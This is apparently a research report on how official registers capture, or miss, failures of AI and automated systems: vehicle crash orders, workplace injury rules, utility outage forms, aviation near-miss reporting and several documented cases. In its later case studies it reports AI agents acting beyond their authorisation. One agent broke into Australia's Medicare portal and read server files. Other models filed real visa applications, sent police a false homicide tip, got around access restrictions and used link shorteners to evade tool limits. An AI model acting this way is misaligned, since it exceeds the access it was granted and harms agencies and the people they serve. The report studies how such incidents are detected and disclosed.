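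Under this test, a company only has to decide whether the automation was on, not whether it caused the crash, which is the hardest step in reporting. The duty to report begins as soon as the company hears of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

For both kinds of system, companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the damage is smaller but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle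 involved.

NHTSA relaxed several of these rules in June 2025. Until then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file a report every month even when nothing had happened, and several companies had to report the same crash. For Level 2 systems, towing a vehicle from a crash no longer triggers a report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that staff often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that companies usually phoned about the worst crashes without waiting for the form. The agency estimates that the paperwork will take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. After reading 14 public comments in 2026, most of which supported the order, NHTSA kept it unchanged. The order runs until April 2028.

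The number of reports has grown quickly. NHTSA's first data release, in 2022, contained 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. The agency now expects about 5,425 a year, plus 3,704 initial reports on Level 2 systems, though both are planning estimates and it calls the second a high-end one. 快科技's *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of a count by the news site Electrek, puts Tesla's Level 2 crashes in 2025 at 1,043 and its share of all such reports since the order began at about 85%. If that share held in 2025, the whole industry had roughly 1,200 Level 2 crashes that year.

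The order can reveal a fault before anyone is seriously injured. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes the agency identified involving vehicles that used Avride's software. The vehicles changed lanes into the path of others or failed to slow for stopped ones. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat each time, and only one crash caused an injury, which was minor. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace the software. Few of these crashes would have made the news, and none would have met the injury threshold in the EU's definition of a serious incident.

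### What the crash data leave out

The 30-second test shows that automation was present, but not that it was at fault. For *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without a human in certain areas and conditions. They found 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in 23 of them. In most of the others, somebody else probably made the mistake.

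To identify those 159 crashes, the researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and updates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter because the vehicle was not on a public road, a human was driving, or the event was too trivial to count as a crash, such as a vehicle scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Of the 736 incidents that remained, 78% were too slight for most people to have called the police. The thresholds that NHTSA introduced in 2025 should remove some of these minor reports, but the researchers conclude that reading descriptions one by one is unsustainable as fleets grow.

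Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions its maker had designed the system for, and the narrative. These are probably the three most useful fields for working out why a system failed. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read had redactions, and some were blank. According to 快科技, Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted very little. Tesla has argued that publication would harm it financially.

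Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars stopped from the public file. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three further deaths found in the filings and raised the same doubt about what the public can learn from them. NHTSA may know far more because it receives the unredacted reports, which other carmakers and independent researchers don't.

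Other crashes never enter the data because the manufacturer doesn't find out about them. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit little data may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and even then may not learn that the system was on. A company with good telemetry can therefore appear to have more crashes than one without it. Tesla's 85% share may partly reflect this, along with the number of its cars on the road and how often people use the system. Companies don't have to report mileage, so nobody can turn most of the counts into rates.

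The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, blames part of the problem on a lack of rules for data recorders. It argues in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that inconsistent recording hinders crash investigations and makes NHTSA's Level 2 database less useful.

The order also excludes near misses, because a crash requires physical impact. If a driver grabs the wheel and narrowly avoids a cyclist, the company does not have to report it. NHTSA can still consider near misses when it looks for defects, and anyone can report one to its safety hotline, but that relies on drivers choosing to call.

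The order also doesn't cover the forklift that failed to detect a worker, because it applies only to vehicles built mainly for public roads and to crashes on roads that the public can use. Cyngn, which makes driverless industrial vehicles, is one of the 106 companies on NHTSA's list, but it wouldn't have to report a collision inside a customer's warehouse. The workplace regulator would handle that collision, but only if the injury were serious enough.

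### Injuries at work

Since 2015, most US employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours when someone is admitted to hospital or loses a limb, a finger or an eye because of an accident at work. They must report a death within eight hours. The employer gives the place, the time, the kind of injury, the names of those hurt, a contact person and a brief description of what happened. OSHA does not ask about software or automation. It publishes the descriptions in a file that anyone can download, but the file leaves out the many states that run their own workplace safety schemes.

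After a worker is hospitalized, the employer will describe what struck the worker. "Employee's foot was run over by a cart" fully answers OSHA's question, but it doesn't show whether a person was pushing the cart or a navigation system was steering it.

British employers report to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or, for some premises such as most warehouses and shops, to the local council. RIDDOR covers less severe injuries than OSHA's rule, including those that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days. The employer picks a type of accident from a list, such as contact with moving machinery or being hit by a vehicle, and writes a description. The list has no entry for software failure. HSE publishes counts by industry and type of accident but not the reports, so researchers can't search the descriptions as they can in the US.

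RIDDOR does include some events in which nobody gets hurt. Its list of "dangerous occurrences" includes the collapse, overturning or failure of a load-bearing part of lifting equipment. If the port crane were in Britain and its overdue cable snapped, the port would have to report the failure even if the load fell on empty concrete. The forklift's near miss with a worker would not be on the list, because nothing collapsed and the truck stayed upright.

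Both systems are better at recording sudden injuries than slow ones. OSHA's rule on hospital admissions covers only those within 24 hours of a work-related incident, and a back injury from weeks of heavy loads assigned by software may have no single incident that starts the 24 hours. Most employers with more than ten workers must keep an injury log, where the injury might appear as a strain with no mention of the software. RIDDOR covers a seven-day injury only if it results from an accident, which excludes most strains that build up gradually.

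### Searching injury records for robots

When a register has no field for automation, researchers have to search its descriptions for keywords. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne searched the federal census of fatal work injuries this way and found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power had struck the worker, and many of those workers were doing maintenance on the robot at the time. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths.

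Sanders, Şener and Chen applied a similar idea to OSHA's reports in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024). They identified 77 accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which resulted in 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

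These studies include many accidents that have nothing to do with AI, so their totals don't measure AI failures. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements and have no AI. If one hits a technician inside its cage, it is probably because somebody left the power on.

Keyword searches also miss accidents that did involve automation. A report may call a self-driving pallet mover a "cart", a "tugger" or "the vehicle", and a search for robots won't find it. Reports are even less likely to use a searchable term for software that plans work or sets a conveyor's speed. If the employer's description never mentioned automation, no search term will reveal that it was involved.

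The small totals might still be good news. If robots had been severely injuring thousands of workers, even these records would probably show some sign of it. The two studies are better evidence against a large hidden toll from conspicuous machines than against one from scheduling or task-assignment software, because an injury report would not describe software as having struck a worker.

### Power cuts, contaminated water and cyber incidents

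For utilities, much of the attention has gone to cyber incidents. Under CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the implementing rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finalize it. In July 2026, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target of September, but the final text did not go to the White House for review until 1 October. It was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

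A failure with no attacker is probably outside CIRCIA, because the Act concerns events that jeopardise information systems "without lawful authority". A water company's pump optimiser has authority to run the pumps, even if it runs them badly, because the company bought it and switched it on. If an AI agent entered a utility's network without permission, as OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's, the event might qualify.

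CISA's current form also focuses on attackers. Mascellino reports that the version released in November has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and uses a framework for classifying adversaries' behaviour to describe what happened. This makes sense for an agency trying to connect hacking campaigns, but an engineer would struggle to use the form to report an optimiser that had learned the wrong thing.

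Power cuts are different because utilities must report large ones whatever the cause. US utilities file Form DOE-417 with the Department of Energy. They have six hours to report a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer, and one hour to report more urgent events, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for at least 15 minutes. The form's listed causes include equipment failure, weather, operator action and cyber events. If an AI controller disconnected the wrong line, the outage could be recorded under any of these except weather, depending on who filled in the form and how much they knew by then. If only 30,000 customers lost power, the 50,000-customer trigger wouldn't apply.

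The electricity industry also has a register that comes much closer to recording software failures. Every quarter, owners of high-voltage equipment report to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation any "misoperations" of protection systems, the devices that disconnect a line when they detect a fault. A device misoperates if it trips when it shouldn't or fails to trip when it should, even if no customer loses power. The categories of cause include incorrect settings and logic errors. This works partly because engineers know exactly what a protection device should do, whereas the correct output of a demand forecast is harder to determine.

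US drinking water rules, like outage reporting, focus on the result. A water system must warn its customers within 24 hours of contamination that poses an immediate risk to health. The federal record of violations lists the contaminant and the rule the system broke. If a pump optimiser caused bacterial contamination, the record would list the bacteria but not the optimiser's role.

Utilities themselves may not know what caused an incident. Robert Lee writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that too many industrial operators cannot establish whether an attack, a malfunction or a human error was the cause. Many monitor only their office computers. Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial equipment, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But his argument matches the advice from CISA and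 its partner agencies to log AI decisions separately, which would hardly be necessary if operators already did so.

More reporting can still leave the evidence scattered. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility may owe reports on a single cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. European utilities face similarly overlapping laws in NIS2 and the CER Directive.

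### Near misses in aviation

The registers above mostly record events that caused damage, but aviation has a separate system for events that ended well. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and has received well over a million reports. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant who sees something unsafe can report it in confidence. NASA analysts may phone the person for details, then remove anything that would identify those involved. They can send an alert to the FAA or a manufacturer, and they add many of the reports to a public database.

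NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. This gives people a selfish reason to describe their own mistakes, and those descriptions are often the most valuable part of the reports.

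Crews mention automation in these reports because they know it is there. A pilot can write that the autopilot levelled off at the wrong altitude, and describe what it displayed and what the crew had entered. NASA's analysts can label this a human-machine interface problem. The forklift driver, who knew that the brake had failed to engage, could write an equally useful account. A benefits officer looking at a plausible but wrong risk score would not see an error to report.

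A regulator's promise not to penalize people who report would also reassure a forklift driver less than a pilot, because the driver is more likely to fear the shift manager than the regulator. NASA's system is good for discovering that a problem exists, but it cannot provide a failure rate because nobody knows what proportion of near misses people report.

### Coverage by sector

The table summarises what official registers in the US and Britain record. It leaves out companies' own accident books and maintenance logs, which may contain much more.

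| Sector | Is harm recorded? | Is AI involvement recorded? | Are near misses recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road transport | Yes, though many minor crashes go unreported | Yes in the US for the companies NHTSA has named | No, a crash needs an impact |
| Warehousing | Severe injuries in the US, a wider range in Britain | Only if the employer happens to mention it | In Britain, a few types such as collapsed lifting equipment |
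| Manufacturing | As for warehousing | As for warehousing; the word "robot" sometimes helps | In Britain, a few types such as burst pressure vessels |
| Energy and water | Large power cuts and contaminated drinking water | No, apart from some faults in grid protection devices | Partly for the electricity grid, rarely for water |
| City services | Crashes and injuries, but not wrong decisions as such | No | No |

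Road crashes involving AI are well recorded partly because NHTSA set up a system for reporting them. Before 2021, ordinary US crash records had much the same weakness as injury reports have now. In the supporting statement for its order, NHTSA explains that its older early warning reports from manufacturers don't identify vehicles with automated driving or Level 2 systems, so the agency could have received a report of a death without learning that software had been steering.

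Accident registers cover city services least well, because much of the harm there doesn't involve an accident. The police may record a collision that results from a badly timed traffic signal, but a wrongly refused benefit claim never reaches a safety regulator.

### How a register can hold the accident and lose the cause

Suppose the parcel depot whose scheduler kept postponing conveyor maintenance is in the US, and the injured worker spends the night in hospital. The depot would have to tell OSHA by the next day. Its report might read "employee struck by torn conveyor belt", which would be true and would fully meet the depot's legal duty without mentioning the scheduler.

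The deadline is part of the reason. Within 24 hours, the manager knows who got hurt and which machine was involved. Finding out why the belt tore could take weeks of reading maintenance records, and finding out why the maintenance kept being rescheduled could take longer. A short deadline helps get an inspector to the site before someone cleans up, but it means the first report describes the injury and little else. OSHA has no general rule requiring the employer to add the cause later.

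NHTSA's order requires companies to update their reports only when they receive new information about certain fields. They do not have to look for that information, so even in the best of these registers, the cause of an incident can remain unknown if nobody investigates it.

Take the invented figures for industrial failures in the reporting funnel, where people detect 600 out of 1,000 failures. Suppose the law then works perfectly, so that every detected failure within its scope, or 90% of them, enters a register, making 540 records. If people recognise AI as the cause in only 30% of cases, 162 of the records will mention it and the other 378 will look like ordinary accidents. This is far better than the 11 failures that reached a public repository in the original example, but more than two-thirds of the AI failures in the register are still unlabelled.

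Those unlabelled records have some value. An investigator who later suspects a particular conveyor scheduler could search the register for depots with torn belts and ask which software they used. That would be impossible if nobody had recorded the failures. But the investigator would need a suspicion to start with, and would have to contact the depots one at a time.

### Would an added field be enough?

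A regulator might reasonably reply that the basic reporting systems already work. Employers know how to report injuries, utilities know how to report power cuts, and inspectors understand cranes and conveyors better than an AI agency would. On this view, governments need only add one question to each form, such as whether an automated system was controlling the equipment. This would cost little, and NHTSA's experience with Avride suggests that it could also be effective, because a pattern appeared once reports identified which company's software was driving.

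NHTSA's older early warning reports lacked information on automation, but adding a field for it would not have been of much use on its own. Manufacturers had to report a death only if someone had already claimed or alleged a defect, they reported once a quarter, and companies that merely operated automated vehicles didn't have to report at all. The agency also needed to require reports from more companies, change what triggered a report and shorten the deadlines.

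People also have to fill in the field correctly. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it is still working with them to correct the data. A depot manager deciding whether a conveyor "uses AI" has less guidance than these vehicle makers and software developers, which have engineers and lawyers and choose between two categories that the order defines.

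The question works best for equipment that moves and has an on/off state. A car's computer can record whether driver assistance was on 30 seconds before impact, and a driverless pallet mover could do the same. For these machines, adding a field to the report form is probably the simplest improvement, and it would have made the robot studies much easier. The question would work less well for the parcel depot, where an honest manager would answer no because the scheduler wasn't controlling the belt when it tore.

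Changing the question to whether any software had influenced the equipment's operation or maintenance would cover the scheduler, but it would also cover almost every other accident in a modern warehouse, including those where a spreadsheet set the shift rota. The regulator would have thousands of positive answers and little idea which to follow up.

Benefit decisions have no accident form to change. A tribunal records whether a claimant won an appeal, but it may never learn that a score led to the refusal, and it has no record of claimants who don't appeal.

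## Investigated failures in cities, warehouses and factories

A tribunal can find out how a benefit decision went wrong without the public hearing of it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in five cases that the government had not proved the debts an automated scheme had raised against welfare recipients. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. The department that ran the scheme did not appeal to a higher level, where rulings were public, and it kept raising debts in the same way until November 2019.

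That scheme, known as Robodebt, is one of seven cases documented well enough to show how a failure came to light. Three involve welfare systems, two involve industrial robots, and in the other two an AI agent acted on a public body's website without permission.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme meant to recover overpaid benefits. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office passed on only annual totals. When the two didn't match, a computer system sent the recipient a request to explain the difference. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

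Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The annual total is $26,000, an average of $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system would therefore calculate that this person had earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and failed to declare $13,000 in all. Averaging is accurate only for people with a steady income, which people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have.

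When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had already collected about A$751 million of this.

Robodebt's automated system went into full use in the second half of 2016, and by the turn of the year newspapers were running many stories about people disputing their debts. The letters sent recipients to an online portal, so they could see that a computer was involved. Robodebt therefore passed the detection and attribution stages of the reporting funnel within months.

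Disclosure took much longer, because the most important fact was in government files. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not find the scheme unlawful, and the royal commission later concluded that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office. In 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, but the government cancelled the debt, so the court never ruled on it. Another recipient, Deanna Amato, went ahead with her own case, and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful in November 2019, five years after the first legal advice.

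Robodebt was probably not AI. Officials wrote the rule, the system learned nothing from data, and the calculation was simple arithmetic. It wasn't an alignment failure either, since the system did what the department had asked. But the people who received the letters had much the same experience as people harmed by a machine-learning model's errors, and the case would be just as useful to another government planning to automate its debt recovery. A reporting law that applied only to AI would probably have left it out.

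### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for the risk that they were breaking the rules, and investigated people with high scores. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, and the city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations.

Recipients had almost no chance of noticing a problem, because a letter calling someone in for an investigation looks the same whether the city chose that person at random, acted on a neighbour's tip or followed a score. Some people knew they had been investigated several times but not why, so the case could easily have ended there, with no one able to connect the investigations to the score.

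Rotterdam's own audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reviewed the city's algorithms in 2021 and warned that the welfare model could produce biased results, partly because it used information such as language skills that can stand in for a migrant background. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year. The auditors showed a risk of discrimination, but outsiders still couldn't tell how the model treated particular groups.

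The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED answered that question in *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, published in March 2023. After a long series of information requests, they obtained the model and its training data, then changed one characteristic at a time to see how the score moved. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised it. The reporters also found that the model was not very good at identifying people who had broken the rules.

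One likely reason is the training data. The city wanted to know who was breaking the rules now, but it could only train the model on who had been caught before, which depended partly on whom officials had chosen to investigate. If they had looked harder at single mothers, the records would contain more rule-breaking by single mothers, whatever the true rate. This resembles an alignment failure, because the model could fit its training data well and still not do what the city meant it to do. The problem is also hard for the city to notice, because the model produced a ranked list of names as intended, and investigators found some violations among them.

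Amsterdam knew about these problems and tried to build a fair version. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, which MIT Technology Review published in June 2025 with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a model meant to pick out benefit applications that needed a closer look. The model used only 15 characteristics, and the city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. When tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, the developers reweighted the training data until the difference had largely gone.

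In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications for about three months. This time the model was biased in a different direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city abandoned it that November.

Reporting worked better here than in the other two welfare cases, but this case may also be the least likely of the three to count as an incident. The city measured bias during the pilot, stopped when the results were poor and gave reporters access to its work. An editor could reasonably decide that no documented harm had occurred. Yet the pilot showed that a model can pass a fairness test on old data and fail the same test on new applicants, which another city would badly want to know.

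### A factory death and a warehouse fire

It was clear without an audit that a robot had killed Regina Elsea in June 2016. She was a 20-year-old temporary worker at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. An assembly line stopped because of a sensor fault, and she went into the robots' enclosure with several colleagues to fix it. A robot restarted and crushed her.

The workplace regulator, OSHA, investigated for six months and proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against the factory and two staffing agencies. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to the federal crime of wilfully violating a safety standard and causing a death. The standard requires employers to make sure workers cut off a machine's power and lock the switch before they go near its moving parts. Nobody had done so that night, and according to prosecutors, supervisors knew workers often skipped this step.

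The robot did what it was built to do once the fault had cleared. No finding in the case suggests AI was involved, and better software might not have saved Elsea. The case is useful mainly because it shows how much work it takes to trace an injury to its cause. Investigators needed months, interviews and legal powers to establish why the power was on and who had tolerated it. A badly chosen objective in a scheduling system would take at least as much effort to find, and OSHA's inspectors would have less reason to look for it.

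The fire at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, got no comparable public explanation. Ocado sells groceries online, and in its newer warehouses central software directs battery-powered robots that run close together along a grid on top of stacks of crates. On 16 July 2021 three of the robots collided and a fire broke out. Hundreds of staff had to leave the building and around 100 firefighters attended, but nobody was seriously hurt. Within days, Ocado told customers and investors that the collision had caused the fire and that less than 1% of the grid was damaged.

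Detection took minutes, and disclosure was quick because a listed company could hardly keep quiet about a fire that stopped it from delivering groceries. But "three robots collided" doesn't explain the cause. A broken wheel could have stopped one robot in the path of the others, a position sensor could have been wrong, or the control software could have sent them to the same place. A broken wheel would be an ordinary mechanical fault, but a software error would matter to every warehouse that used the software. Ocado also sells its technology to supermarkets in other countries, so it was in a good position to warn them privately. This case has the thinnest evidence of the seven because it rests on the company's own short account rather than an independent investigation.

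### The agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is the best documented of the cases involving AI agents, because a senator asked for the government's correspondence. The minister responsible tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November 2026, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

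OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then tried Services Australia's Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data. According to OpenAI's later email, it also read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

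Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the agent was running on an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

This was an alignment failure rather than a breakdown. The agent was competently collecting information about medical spending, but by a method that neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had authorised. A crash or an error message might have alerted someone at OpenAI the same day. Services Australia learned of the break-in only when OpenAI wrote to it.

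| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | – |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | at least 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 4 |
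| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies hear of it | 4 |
| 24 September | The public hears of it | 5 |

OpenAI discovered the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. The number of runs helps explain the first delay. The case became known because OpenAI had kept records detailed enough to reconstruct what one agent had done on one night in June.

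The email then went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. It described a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had already used it. Services Australia first checked whether the flaw was real, as it would with any tip. This was sensible, and its technicians were already strengthening the system while they checked. But at first they told their superiors about a possible weakness in a website, rather than that an American company's AI had broken into it, which was the news that would matter to a prime minister.

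The official review of the case, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, similarly finds that the government's procedures are well designed for malicious attacks but not for identifying novel incidents of this kind. Because officials were unsure whether the incident was new, they didn't consider its wider implications early. The review also calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

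Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations in New York. He believed then that no personal information had been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The next day, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

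Five days after the speech, OpenAI confirmed in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed more than one Australian government website without authorisation, and apologised. It later told a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider requiring misaligned behaviour to be reported within a fixed time, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty yet.

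### Visa applications and a false police tip

An Anthropic model whose task was to fill out a practice copy of a visa application filed 20 incomplete applications with the State Department. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. Anthropic found them in an internal review and told US officials in early October.

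The model's goal was presumably some version of "complete this form", and the live site let it do so. Nothing on the screen would have looked like a failure. Visa offices also routinely receive incomplete applications, so an official who opened one would have had little reason to suspect that a machine was involved.

The same review found a more serious case. In July, a different Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about a homicide through the Philadelphia police's portal for unsolved cases. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and a detective would probably assume a person had written it.

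Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts the behaviour into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local governments. Anthropic says it told every agency involved and briefed the White House, and it judges the real-world impact minimal.

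The report does not name any of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are fair reasons, but leaving out the names makes the company's public account less useful. The public learned the names of the State Department and the Philadelphia police from the press and the agencies. A town whose property records appeared in the same report might never be connected with it, and another town that uses the same software wouldn't know to check its own logs.

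Anthropic has since switched off some live web access in its tests and added oversight, according to EconoTimes. To its credit, it found and disclosed these cases itself, but that means almost all the evidence about what happened comes from the company whose model was at fault. In the Medicare case, readers can compare OpenAI's account with a government review and the agency's own emails.

### How each case became public

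| Case | Who noticed | Time until public | Route | Step that nearly stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recipients | Months for the wrong debts, five years for the legal flaw | Press, court case, royal commission | Disclosure |
| Rotterdam | City auditors | About four years | Audit, then reporters with access to the model | Attribution |
| Amsterdam | The city's own evaluation | Months | City's decision, then reporters | Scope |
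| Ajin factory | Co-workers | Almost immediate | Press, OSHA investigation, guilty plea | Scope, since there was no sign of AI |
| Ocado warehouse | Staff | Almost immediate for the fire | Emergency response, company statement | Disclosure of the underlying cause |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's review | 97 days | Email to the agency, prime minister's speech | Detection |
| Visa applications | Anthropic's review | Over four months after the first | Company report | Detection |

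The accidents became public fastest because people notice fire engines and ambulances. Robodebt and Rotterdam's model took longest, and both needed someone who could demand documents or would keep asking for them. A court and then a royal commission did this for Robodebt, and an audit office and then journalists did it in Rotterdam. A small town may not have its own audit office or a newspaper that can pursue information requests for a year.

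In the two agent cases, the developer had the best evidence, and the public bodies knew nothing until the developer told them. OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves and had full transcripts. In industry, the warehouse or factory usually sees the accident, while the company that trained the model does not. If a logistics company had been running the same agent on its own computers, the transcript might have stayed on a server without anyone reviewing it.

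The delays in these cases also had different causes. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and then at least another 29 to report it. Anthropic took about two months or more to find the false tip but told the police within a couple of weeks. A deadline that starts at discovery would have helped more in Australia. Under a 15-day limit like California's, counted from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The same limit would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

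The AI Incident Database includes both Robodebt, which may not have been AI, and the Ocado fire, whose cause is not publicly known. On its "About" page, the database encourages people to submit an event when they are in doubt, which helps explain why borderline cases get in. But submissions depend heavily on one person. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has 902 new incidents on the database's leaderboard, while the next named contributor has 93. Robodebt was national news for years, so he or someone else was bound to notice it. An audit report in Dutch about a city's welfare model is much less likely to be noticed, and a torn conveyor belt reported in a local paper is even less likely to be.

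### What the cases leave out

These cases are good evidence of how failures can happen, regardless of how common such failures are. The Rotterdam case alone proves that a model can influence thousands of investigations for years without the people affected being able to identify it. The case of one Medicare portal proves that a government can be unaware of an AI agent's break-in for almost three months.

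However, these cases can't be used to estimate that frequency. OpenAI's review, unlike the other sources, has a total number of runs, in the billions, but a breach rate calculated from it would be unreliable. The number of breaches found depends on what the reviewers searched for, and most of the runs probably offered no opportunity to break into anything. For the welfare systems, it isn't even clear what to count, since Robodebt could be one failure or 433,000.

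The seven cases are also unusual in having come to light. They involved a fire, a death, a national scandal, two Dutch cities with demanding auditors or unusually open officials, and two AI companies that store transcripts and were under intense public scrutiny. None of these conditions applies to the parcel depot whose scheduler kept postponing conveyor maintenance. None of the seven cases involves a port, a waterworks or a traffic signal. This could be because AI works well in those places, or because its failures there are recorded as worn cables and burst pipes.

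The delays in the table are biased too. The collection was made in December 2026, so it includes only those 2026 failures that became public within months. Robodebt and Rotterdam are old enough to show a long delay. The table is therefore not evidence that AI companies disclose failures faster than governments do. Some of the agents' actions from this summer may be recorded in transcripts that no one has read.

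## Surveys, lists of deployed systems and estimates of what goes unreported

Individual cases can't show how often AI fails, and neither can a count of incidents on its own. Companies reported 537 incidents to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in 2024 in which automated vehicles were involved in injury or property damage, and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles even though the count almost doubled.

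Mengesha and colleagues measured exposure in miles driven, which they had to piece together from an industry association's totals and the mileage milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, posted on social media. They scaled up Waymo's miles using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these estimates would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, and either would still be a fall.

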